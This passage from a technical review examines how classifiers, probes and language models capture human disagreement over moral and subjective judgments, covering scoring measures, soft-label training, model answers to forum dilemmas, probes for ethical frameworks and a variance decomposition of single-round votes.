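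Their results on hate speech show that this design depends on training a shared language model. The data were 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators and at least three labels per post. A language model fine-tuned on majority labels scored 57.3 on F1 against the majority vote. Eighteen separately fine-tuned models, one per annotator, scored 53.5 when their predictions were combined, while separate outputs on top of one shared model scored 59.5. Every label updates the shared model, so each output benefits from posts that its annotator never saw. Probes don't get this benefit because the language model is frozen. The outputs share nothing that training can improve, and each one is a small probe fitted to one person's labels.

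The number of labels per person therefore matters. In a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and some had no positive example of a given emotion. The shared model scored below the majority-label baseline on four of the six emotions, although the ranges overlapped. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators who had labelled the most comments, the model scored above the baseline on four of six. This design can't be used with Scruples, which doesn't identify its voters.

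### Gaussian process probes

A different way to handle the probe's own ignorance is to keep many possible probes instead of one. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, start from a prior distribution over linear functions of the hidden state and update it with each labelled example. An example affects predictions for other inputs according to how similar their hidden states are, measured roughly by the angle between the vectors. For a new hidden state h, the result is a whole distribution for g(h), the probability of a positive label. Wang and colleagues summarise it with three quantities:

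- The judged probability is the mean, E[g(h)].
- "Alea", the fuzziness of the label, is E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)]. Its maximum is log 2, or 0.69.
- "Episteme", the probe's knowledge, is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(h). It rises as that distribution narrows.

Wang and colleagues use an olive as their example. In a 1978 study, about 60% of people said that an olive is a fruit. The probe gave a judged probability of 57%, with an alea of 0.63 and an episteme of 2.3, which indicates plenty of evidence that the label is fuzzy. They then introduced an invented word, "blicket", for an olive in a martini glass, and asked whether an olive on a tree is a blicket. The judged probability was 91%, but the episteme was only 0.49, which indicates that the 91% rests on almost no data. An ordinary probe's output would not have shown this.

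To test the method, Wang and colleagues took computer-generated images of shapes and flipped positive labels at random. When they flipped half of them, a collection of 100 ordinary probes trained on resampled data produced outputs near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. The Gaussian process probe's output settled around 0.5. However, its alea is unreliable while episteme is low. The prior in these tests favored clear-cut labels, so with few examples alea could be low even for labels that were equally likely to be positive or negative.

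All of these tests used image models. Inoshita and Ueno (2026) split uncertainty in a related way for text in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. They drew 30 sets of weights for a linear probe on RoBERTa, trained to recognise 28 emotions. The average entropy of the 30 predictions measures fuzziness. The entropy of the average prediction minus this value measures how much the 30 probes disagree, which reflects a lack of data. For probes trained on soft labels, the fuzziness of an emotion correlated with how often annotators disagreed about it, at 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data. With only about 23 emotions, the validation correlation has a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78.

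None of these methods explains why people disagree. With enough votes, the car and nursing home cases would both get a predicted share of 60%, a high concentration and an alea near 0.67. Per-annotator outputs come closest, because they can show that the same people keep voting together. But an output trained on one answer per case can't distinguish a lasting conviction from a guess that the annotator would change the next day.

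### Scoring a predicted distribution

Accuracy is a poor score for these probes. On the nursing-home case, it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% "wrong" as equally correct because both match the majority verdict. Cross-entropy scores them differently. Subtracting the entropy of the votes, −Σⱼ sⱼ log sⱼ, from the cross-entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the forecast matches the vote shares exactly.

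*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition, Learning with Disagreements, that replaced cross-entropy with simpler distances. The paper cites earlier work that found cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. For unordered labels, the competition used the Manhattan distance, Σⱼ |sⱼ − pⱼ|, which ranges from 0 to 2. With two verdicts, this is twice the error in the vote share, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.2 when the actual share is 60%.

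Manhattan distance ignores any order among the answers. Suppose everyone rates an act 5 on a scale of wrongness from 1 to 6. A forecast that everyone will choose 6 and a forecast that everyone will choose 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted probability would have to move along the scale to match the actual ratings, so it is 1 for the first forecast and 4 for the second. It suits ratings, but not the forum's five codes, which have no natural order.

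A system that predicts each annotator's verdict can be scored by the fraction it gets wrong. For a case with n annotators, this is (1/n) Σₖ |tₖ − pₖ|, where tₖ is annotator k's actual verdict and pₖ is the predicted one, each coded as 0 or 1. For ratings, Leonardelli and colleagues divide each difference by the range of the scale.

The Manhattan distance has its own drawback when votes are few, because it can favor an overconfident forecast. If 90% of people would condemn a story, three voters will all say "wrong" 73% of the time. A correct forecast of 90% has an expected distance of 0.29 from the observed votes, while a forecast of 100% has an expected distance of only 0.20. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the true share always has the best expected score, but it becomes infinite if a forecast assigns exactly zero to a verdict somebody gave. *What Majority Labels Hide* gives cross-entropy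 a lesser role for this reason, since the language models it tests answer with whole numbers of votes, such as none out of three. A probe's output passes through a sigmoid or softmax and never reaches exactly zero, so cross-entropy is the safer choice for a probe trained on Scruples, which has a median of eight votes.

Fifteen teams entered the 2025 competition. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, so the results bear on moral verdicts only by analogy. The irony dataset had 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, with about five people judging each exchange. The best system reached a Manhattan distance of 0.42 on it, compared with 0.52 for always predicting the most common distribution. Individual judges were much harder to predict. The best system got 28.9% of their answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most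 frequent answer, and no other team improved on that baseline significantly.

The top three teams all predicted individual annotators' labels and then counted the predictions to get a distribution. The winner, Opt-ICL, gave a fine-tuned language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples helped greatly, while adding age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. But every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results provide little evidence about predicting the verdicts of people outside the training data, as a probe of forum opinion must.

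A probe can also have a low average distance and still fail to identify the contested cases. One way to check for this, which Plank lists among earlier measures, is to correlate the entropy of the predicted distribution with the entropy of the votes across cases. The correlation is high only if the predictions are less certain for the cases on which people split.

### Soft labels against majority labels

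In 2020, Lourie and colleagues compared the losses in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and measured cross-entropy (lower is better) against the votes on the development set.

| Training loss | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Dilemmas, BERT | Dilemmas, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft labels | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
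| Counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Soft labels and the Dirichlet-multinomial loss beat majority labels everywhere, but only slightly. For RoBERTa on the Anecdotes, the gain of 0.016 is about a twentieth of the distance to the BEST estimate. The gains are small partly because Lourie and colleagues first applied temperature scaling to every model, which divides all its scores by a single number chosen to fit held-out data. This corrects general overconfidence, the most obvious fault of training on majority labels. Training on counts did worse on the Anecdotes, probably because a few stories have thousands of votes. On the Dilemmas, every training pair has five annotators, so counts and soft labels give the same loss apart from a constant factor. BERT's scores for the two still differ by 0.004, which suggests that differences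 of that size are noise from tuning.

In this comparison, as in most later ones, the researchers trained the whole model. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states to fit the labels, so success shows that a model can learn vote shares, not that a probe could have predicted them from the frozen model. Two studies from 2026 come closer to probing.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small two-layer networks on frozen embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained model produces for a whole text or image. Their data covered politeness, ambiguous photographs and inference between sentences. Soft labels lowered the KL divergence from the annotators on all three: from 0.430 to 0.361 for politeness, from 0.596 to 0.406 for photographs and from 0.367 to 0.319 for inference. The abstract gives an average reduction of 32%, but these reductions are 16%,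 32% and 13%, which average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on inference and hardly changed on the others. The correlation between predicted and human entropy on inference rose from 0.13 to only 0.28, even with 100 annotators per item. Singh and colleagues describe no temperature scaling, so some of the improvement in KL divergence may come from reducing overconfidence, which scaling would also have done.

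Inoshita and Ueno, by contrast, found that before temperature scaling, linear probes did slightly worse when trained on soft labels than on majority labels. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between each prediction and the distribution of labels from the comment's three to five annotators. The unscaled scores for three standard kinds of probe were between 0.516 and 0.524 with majority labels and between 0.528 and 0.538 with soft labels. The soft-label predictions were too flat, and scaling sharpened them, lowering the scores to between 0.470 and 0.482. Inoshita and Ueno give no scaled figures for majority labels, so it is unclear which labels would do better after the same correction. For their own method, which averages the 30 sampled probes, the choice of label made almost no difference.

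The number of votes also matters. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier from scratch and compared soft labels with single votes, drawn at random for each image at the start of each pass through the data. The average loss over such draws equals the soft-label loss. With five votes per image, drawing single votes gave a lower cross-entropy against the full human distribution, 0.560 compared with 0.586. With all the votes available, both methods gave about 0.51, while majority labels gave 0.73. The random draws led the network to a different kind of solution. A linear probe with a small penalty on large weights has only one best solution, so both methods should reach it, and the advantage of drawing single votes may not carry over to probes.

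Other comparisons also find that soft labels help most where people disagree, and that the benefit depends on which score is used. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on ambiguous images, more than on mostly clear handwritten digits. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), hard labels gave the best F1, while soft labels better matched the share of annotators who chose each emotion. There is also little sign that elaborate methods are necessary. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 study in which soft labels, or simply treating each annotator's answer as a separate example, outperformed more complex approaches.

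*What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic comments, reports the effect of the choice of training labels separately for contested and unanimous comments. It covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each labelled by three native speakers of the dialect, who disagreed on 34% of them. Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models in three ways, using majority labels, soft labels or a separate output for each annotator, and tested them on each dialect and on all three together. The choice of labels made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority label.

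Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. Both effects would occur if training on soft labels pulls predictions away from 0 and 1 on all comments. Part of the loss on unanimous comments may come from the use of Manhattan distance. Three annotators can agree even when only 90% of people would give the same label, and the measure then penalises a correct prediction of 90%.

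The models were also poor at identifying contested comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close the model's prediction was to one half, then calculated how often a contested comment ranked above a unanimous one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The fine-tuned models reached between 58% and 67%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 59% to 60%. Soft labels improved the ranking in seven of eight combinations, by at most four percentage points. When the researchers had the models label each comment as contested or not, only soft-label models ever scored better than labeling every comment contested, and they did so by overusing the label. One of them applied it to 56% of the Egyptian comments, although the annotators had split on only 25%.

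## What language models' answers and hidden states carry about moral disagreement

The classifiers compared so far learned from human votes. A language model not trained on such votes may still carry information about which moral questions divide people, because its training text contains many arguments about them. Researchers have looked for this information in models' answers and hidden states, but have measured three different quantities.

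In the nursing-home case, 60% of the human votes were for "wrong". If a researcher puts the case to a model 100 times and gets "wrong" 97 times, that figure shows how much the model's answers vary. If a probe trained on questions about duties outputs 0.9 and another trained on questions about welfare outputs 0.2, the difference shows how much the probes disagree. None of these numbers determines the others. A model might accurately predict the 60% when asked about other people and still give the same answer every time when asked for its own verdict, as many people with firm opinions would.

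### Answers to dilemmas from the forum

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of models' answers to moral questions, used short invented scenarios with two possible actions. Most models gave uncertain answers when the scenario was ambiguous. Newer models are more decisive. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the older Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave the rule-breaking action a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, while larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.1, mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1 and usually favoured keeping the rule. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that training on human preferences penalises noncommittal replies.

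Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, objected that invented dilemmas don't resemble the questions users ask, and compared models with people on real ones. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from r/AmItheAsshole posts of July to December 2024. In one, someone with two children to support refuses to pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. The dataset keeps only the verdicts YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"), and has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The paper reports that 63% of the judgments are YTA and 27% NTA. These add up to only 90%, so at least one figure must be wrong if those are the only two verdicts.

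Each dilemma has a consensus score, the share of voters on the majority side. The scores run from 0.5 to 1 in five equally wide levels, each containing 323 or 324 dilemmas. These near-equal counts make it easy to compare clear and contested cases, but they don't show how often the forum's readers split.

Russo and colleagues tested the models on retellings of the original posts. On the originals, the models tended to side with the narrator even when more than 90% of commenters did not, and they might also have seen those posts in training. GPT-4o-mini retold each story without the forum's framing. It was then asked three times whether the text still resembled a forum post, and only the 7.2% of stories it never flagged were kept. On these retellings, the models did about equally well whether or not the crowd supported the narrator. Readers of the retellings and readers of the originals gave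 similar answers to questions about the main facts, with 86 to 92% agreement. But those questions covered only broad points, such as who was involved and what kind of dispute it was. A retelling of the car story could pass this check and still omit the line about the brakes, and the commenters would then have voted on a different story from the one the models read.

For each dilemma, a model judged the main person's behaviour "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as there were human votes. The measure of distance is

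Δ = |share of people who said "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that said "acceptable"|.

A model's share depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the program always picks the highest-scoring token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to the model's probabilities. The table gives the average gap for some of the ten models and for a "council" that mixes answers from all ten.

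| Source of the answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |

These gaps are large. If the consensus scores are spread evenly within each level, forecasting 50% for every story would give an average gap of 0.25, as would always giving the majority verdict. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a gap of 0.34 or 0.41 means it quite often sided with the minority. Telling the models to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender did not help much, and the gap was still 0.29.

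The gap varied widely around its average, depending on how much people agreed. Models came close to the human share when at least 90% of people agreed, but on the most contested dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council. The constant forecast of 50% had the opposite pattern, with a gap of about 0.05 on the most contested dilemmas and 0.45 on the clearest.

Part of this increase follows from how the gap is calculated. If a model always gives the majority verdict, its gap equals one minus the consensus score, so the gap grows as people split more evenly. The result therefore shows that the models' answers are more one-sided than people's, but not that the models lack information about which dilemmas are contested.

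The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, but one-sided answers have persisted. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on 2,262 requests for social advice, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario, and each model answered 20 times. Where the people split evenly, more than 91% of a model's answers still recommended the same action on average. In 20 coin tosses, the more frequent side would come up 59% of the time on average. The prompt included an instruction to commit to one action, which encourages firm answers but doesn't require the same answer each time. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned that one model advising millions of people in the same direction could narrow the range of choices they consider, though they don't argue that an assistant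 should vary its advice to match the population.

### Where the missing variety can come from

Russo and colleagues also compared people's and models' reasons. They sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories, such as autonomy, honesty and child welfare. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models mostly mentioned values that people also mention often, and rarely mentioned the less common ones.

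This suggested a remedy, which Russo and colleagues call Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each topic, they estimated how often people appeal to each value. For each simulated judge, they then drew a random set of weights from these frequencies and told the model to decide by those weights. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on contested dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. Profiles brought no improvement when they were based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to six broad concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty.

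The figure of 0.05 is lower than sampling error should allow. With 32 answers per dilemma, a model that answered like a fair coin on dilemmas with a consensus score between 0.5 and 0.6 would still miss the human share by about 0.08 on average. The method also used the test data. The value frequencies came from explanations of the same dilemmas, and the setting that controls how far topics may differ from each other was the best of five tried on those dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11, which is a more reliable estimate of the benefit.

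Even so, the experiment indicates that models can produce a wider range of verdicts when the prompt supplies a range of values. It does not establish that the simulated judges resemble the real ones. They could match the 60% rate of "wrong" verdicts on the nursing-home case even if some of them reached their verdicts for reasons that no voter would recognise.

### Asking how other people would vote

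Researchers can also ask a model to predict how annotators' votes will split, rather than ask for its own verdict. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting this prediction for hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. In one condition, they asked the model what percentage of annotators would choose a label. In the other, they asked it for the most likely label ten times and used the frequency of each answer as the prediction. Both prompts included an instruction to consider possible disagreement.

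The stated percentage came closer to the annotators' split than repeated answers did in 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons. It also better indicated which items divided people in 95% of them, measured by the correlation between the predicted variance p(1 − p) and the variance of the human labels. Repeated answers were better only at identifying the majority label. A model's answers can therefore be one-sided even when the model has some information about how people would divide, and a study that only counts repeated answers will miss that information.

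Ni and colleagues mainly tested whether reasoning helps models match the split in human labels. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning through training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On 200 strongly divided items per dataset, the reasoning models were closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of 50 comparisons, and longer reasoning helped little. Ordinary chat models, however, did better with step-by-step reasoning than without it in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples to find out why. In 85% of them, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on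 problems with one correct answer causes this difference.

The forecasts were poor in absolute terms. In the divided items, between a third and a half of annotators chose the less popular label, so always forecasting 50% would never be off by more than 0.17. The language models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.29. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage here, because Ni and colleagues picked these items for their split votes and the models were not told this. But on randomly chosen posts about hate speech, predicted and actual variance correlated at only 0.46 for the best prompted model, compared with 0.55 for a small model fine-tuned on annotators' votes. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement. None of the datasets contains moral verdicts on stories, so it is unclear how well current models would forecast the vote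 on the nursing-home case.

### Disagreement between models

If one model's repeated answers vary too little, disagreement between different models might be a better sign of a contested case. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each study by the same written rules. The researchers measured the models' disagreement on each text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that answered yes. The measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

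Models disagreed with each other much more on the texts that divided the human coders. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, the average disagreement between models was 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

This disagreement is still small. A value of 0.250 corresponds to about 85% of the models giving the same answer, and 0.075 to about 96%. Taubenfeld and colleagues found almost the same level on social advice. They took one answer from each of ten models, and agreement never fell below 83%, even where people split evenly. Ten coin tosses would average 62% agreement. So disagreement between models can help rank cases from clear to contested, but the fraction of models that answer "wrong" is a bad estimate of the fraction of people who would.

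Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the rules. In one task they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement between the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. This kind of ambiguity is more like the car case than the nursing-home case. Disagreement between models could detect unclear stories well but conflicting values poorly. These experiments can't distinguish the two because the coders applied definitions instead of judging right and wrong.

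### Conflict between probes for ethical frameworks

A model's hidden states might contain competing moral considerations that don't appear in its answer. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan looked for such considerations in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a separate linear probe on each of the five parts of the ETHICS dataset, which cover duties (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), character (virtue), justice and everyday moral intuition. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes' accuracy reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

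Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four parts. The deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue examples correctly, but the probe for everyday intuition got only 51% of the justice examples right, which is about chance. The probes stayed confident even when they failed. The researchers conclude that the models do not represent ethics as a single scale from good to bad.

Poor transfer doesn't support that conclusion, because it could come from differences in the form of the questions across the five parts. The justice question is whether a scenario is just, while the virtue question is whether a behaviour reflects a certain trait. The correct answer to a virtue question can be "yes" for cruelty as well as for kindness, so a probe that perfectly tracked how good or bad something is would still fail on the virtue examples.

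To measure internal conflict, Xu and colleagues combined the outputs of the deontology probe, p_d, and the utilitarianism probe, p_u. Each probe's confidence is its distance from one half, scaled to run from 0 to 1: c = 2|p − 0.5|. The conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1, they differ by 0.8 and both confidences are 0.8, so C is 0.64. If they are 0.9 and 0.55, the second probe has low confidence and C is only 0.035. The formula is meant to pick out cases in which both probes are confident and give opposite answers.

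Xu and colleagues read the probes at 90% of the model's depth. The answer is already forming by that point, since Liga and colleagues found that the good-or-bad judgment reaches half its final strength between 60 and 90% of the depth in Llama and Qwen models. For each of three models, Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and generated ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2. They measured how much the answers varied by their entropy in bits, which is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split evenly between two options.

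| Model | Scenarios | Correlation of conflict and entropy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Models tended to answer less consistently when the two probes disagreed. The relationship is modest. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for 13% of the variation in entropy, and leaving out the middle half of the conflict scores tends to make correlations larger. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 selected scenarios entered the analysis. Xu and colleagues attribute the missing scenarios to answers without a clear choice, but also report that fewer than 5% of answers lacked one.

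A larger problem is that subtracting one probe's output from the other's doesn't compare two verdicts on the same act. The deontology probe learned from questions about whether an excuse or a duty was reasonable. The utilitarianism probe learned to predict which of two scenarios, A or B, was more pleasant, and Xu and colleagues assigned scenarios to those positions at random. If that probe outputs 0.9 for a pair, swapping A and B should change the output to 0.1, although nothing has changed morally. With a deontology output of 0.9, the swap would raise the conflict score from 0 to 0.64.

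Xu and colleagues ran further checks after submitting the paper and reported them under its limitations. When they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' outputs for the two versions correlated only weakly, so the probes depended partly on the benchmark's wording. They also tried steering the model by adding a probe's direction to its hidden state as it ran. This changed how often the model chose A over B but did not improve its ethical accuracy, as one would expect if the probe had picked up the answer's position instead of its moral content.

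They also had not controlled for difficulty. A long or confusing scenario could distort the probes' outputs and make the answers erratic even if duty and welfare did not clash. Controlling for it would require testing whether conflict still predicts entropy among scenarios that are equally difficult by simpler measures, such as how predictable the text is or how close the model's scores for A and B are.

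The correlation links conflict between probes to the variability of one model's answers. Even with perfect controls, it wouldn't yet measure human disagreement, because the calculation doesn't include human vote shares. ETHICS couldn't supply them because it leaves out contested cases. People should agree almost unanimously on nearly every scenario in the experiment, so a high conflict score marks a case that most people would find clear.

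### Directions for moral dilemmas

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson studied moral conflict by training probes on stories written as dilemmas. He first trained a probe for each of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory to separate sentences about that concern from neutral ones. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity between these probes' directions was about 0.26, where 0 means two directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. The average for six probes of non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, was 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something, though it could be the emotional tone of moral sentences, which the experiment didn't control for.

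The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of concerns. In one, care conflicts with authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Each dilemma has a matching neutral sentence, and a separate probe for each pair of concerns learned to tell the dilemmas from the neutral sentences. The average accuracy was 94%, but this figure is very imprecise because each probe had only 16 training pairs and about four held-out examples. It is also the best result from any of the 16 layers.

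Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of each dilemma direction could be built from the directions of its two concerns. The score is the squared length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane spanned by those two directions. It is 1 if the direction lies entirely in the plane and about 0.001 for a random direction. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes made from concerns that did not belong to the dilemma. The directions of two dilemmas that shared a concern had a cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two that did not. A larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture gave similar results.

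About 88% of a dilemma direction is therefore unrelated to its two concerns. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of this remainder as specific to conflict and concludes that the model represents moral tension itself instead of a judgment that has already settled it. But much of the 88% could come from differences in style, since the dilemmas are small narratives and the sentences behind the six concerns are plain statements. He gives style as the reason that the dilemma directions form a separate group in the full space of hidden states. This grouping disappears in the part of the space that the six moral directions span. Testing the tension interpretation would require stories in the same style with only one moral concern at stake.

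Nobody voted on these scenarios either. A scenario counts as a dilemma because the model that wrote it was prompted to set two concerns against each other. The nurse's case would have the same label whether 98 of 100 readers approved of her or only 50 did. The directions may help to find stories in which two values are at stake, which is relevant to the nursing-home case, but they don't predict whether people disagree about which value should take priority.

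### Hidden states and human vote shares

Searches, which were not exhaustive, found no study that fits a probe to human vote shares on moral cases. The probing studies described here relate hidden states to labels from benchmark writers or language models. The studies that use human vote shares either examine only models' answers or fine-tune the whole model.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) makes the closest comparison with graded human judgments. Using ratings of how typical an act is of a moral category, such as fairness or cheating, it tested whether more typical acts lie closer to the category's centre in the hidden states of 23 models. The representations appeared to follow the severity of violations better than the strength of virtues. Some opposing categories were poorly separated. The centres for respecting and subverting authority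 pointed in similar directions in 21 of the 23 models, whereas those for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposing directions in all 23.

Typicality differs from vote share. People might all consider refusing to support a father a fairly typical case of disloyalty but disagree about whether it was wrong. An average rating can also hide disagreement, because a middling score can result from everyone choosing the middle of the scale or from half choosing each end.

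*Persona Perspectives* (2026) suggests a way to look for opposing views inside a single model. It trains probes only on uncontroversial statements, true or untrue and moral or immoral, with no persona in the prompt. It then applies the same probes to contested claims while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The hypothesis is that the claim of massive voter fraud in the 2020 election, for example, will register as true under the conservative persona and as untrue under the liberal one. A moral probe used this way could indicate which groups a model associates with each side of a dispute. Turning those readings into a vote share would still require human data on how many people belong to each group and how often its members depart from the expected view.

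## Why one round of votes cannot show what kind of disagreement it holds

Even a model that predicted the forum's vote shares perfectly would not explain them. The car case and the nursing-home case have the same 60% vote share for different reasons, and adding voters won't reveal those reasons if each person votes only once.

### Six sources of a split

Suppose Tom agrees to help a friend move on Saturday but cancels on Friday night, and readers judge whether he did wrong. Small changes to the story can make readers disagree for six different reasons.

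| Source of the split | Version of the story | The same reader a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Tom found a replacement, but some readers miss that line | May notice the line or miss it again |
| Ambiguous wording | Tom had said "I should be there", which some readers take as a promise | Probably reads it the same way |
| Missing facts | Tom gives no reason, so some readers imagine a sick child and others a hangover | Probably imagines the same reason |
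| Within-person instability | Tom has worked six night shifts, and a reader can't decide whether that excuses him | May switch sides |
| Difference between groups | Some readers come from places where friends always help with a move, others from places where people hire movers | Gives the same answer |
| Individual values | Two sisters with the same upbringing disagree about whether tiredness can release anyone from a promise | Gives the same answer |

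Misreadings, ambiguous wording and missing facts leave readers with different understandings of what happened. A clearer story or more careful reading could resolve the resulting disagreements without changing anyone's values. But many of these readers would give the same verdict a week later, so their disagreement can look like a firm moral one.

Majority voting handles only some kinds of disagreement well. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, point out that it removes random mistakes but can amplify a bias that many annotators share. If most readers miss the line about Tom's replacement, the majority label preserves their mistake. The paper also distinguishes difficult cases, which an expert can work out, from ambiguous ones, which even an expert wouldn't know how to label because the instructions don't settle them.

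Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to tell noise from signal. Disagreement is noise when annotators count how often a name occurs in a document, but it is a signal worth keeping when they must draw on their own beliefs, as in judging whether a text is sexist. They concede that tasks of the second type also contain noise. For moral verdicts, this concession matters more than the rule, because all six versions of Tom's story belong to the same type of task.

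### What a second answer adds

Let qᵢ be the probability that person i says "wrong" when asked about a case. It is 0 or 1 for someone who always gives the same answer, and 0.5 for someone who is completely undecided. Draw a person at random, take one vote, and write Y = 1 if it is "wrong" and Y = 0 if it isn't. The expected vote share is s = E[qᵢ], the average over all people. The variance of the vote has two parts:

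Var(Y) = E[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] + Var(qᵢ).

The average variance within a person is E[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] = s − E[qᵢ²], and the variance between people is Var(qᵢ) = E[qᵢ²] − s². The quantity E[qᵢ²] depends on how consistently each person votes, but it cancels when the two parts are added. The variance of a single vote is therefore s(1 − s), which depends only on the vote share. If n randomly chosen people vote once each, without influencing each other, the number of "wrong" votes follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and s, whatever the mix of qᵢ. Collecting more such votes gives a more precise estimate of s but no information about how the variance divides between the two parts.

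Two extreme populations show how much a single round can hide.

| | Everyone has q = 0.6 | 60% always say "wrong", 40% never do |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variance within people | 0.24 | 0 |
| Variance between people | 0 | 0.24 |
| Chance that two strangers agree | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 0.52 | 1.00 |

A person answers the same way twice with probability qᵢ² + (1 − qᵢ)². If everyone has qᵢ = 0.6, this probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, the same as the probability that two different people agree. If everyone has a fixed view, the probability that a person answers the same way twice is 1.

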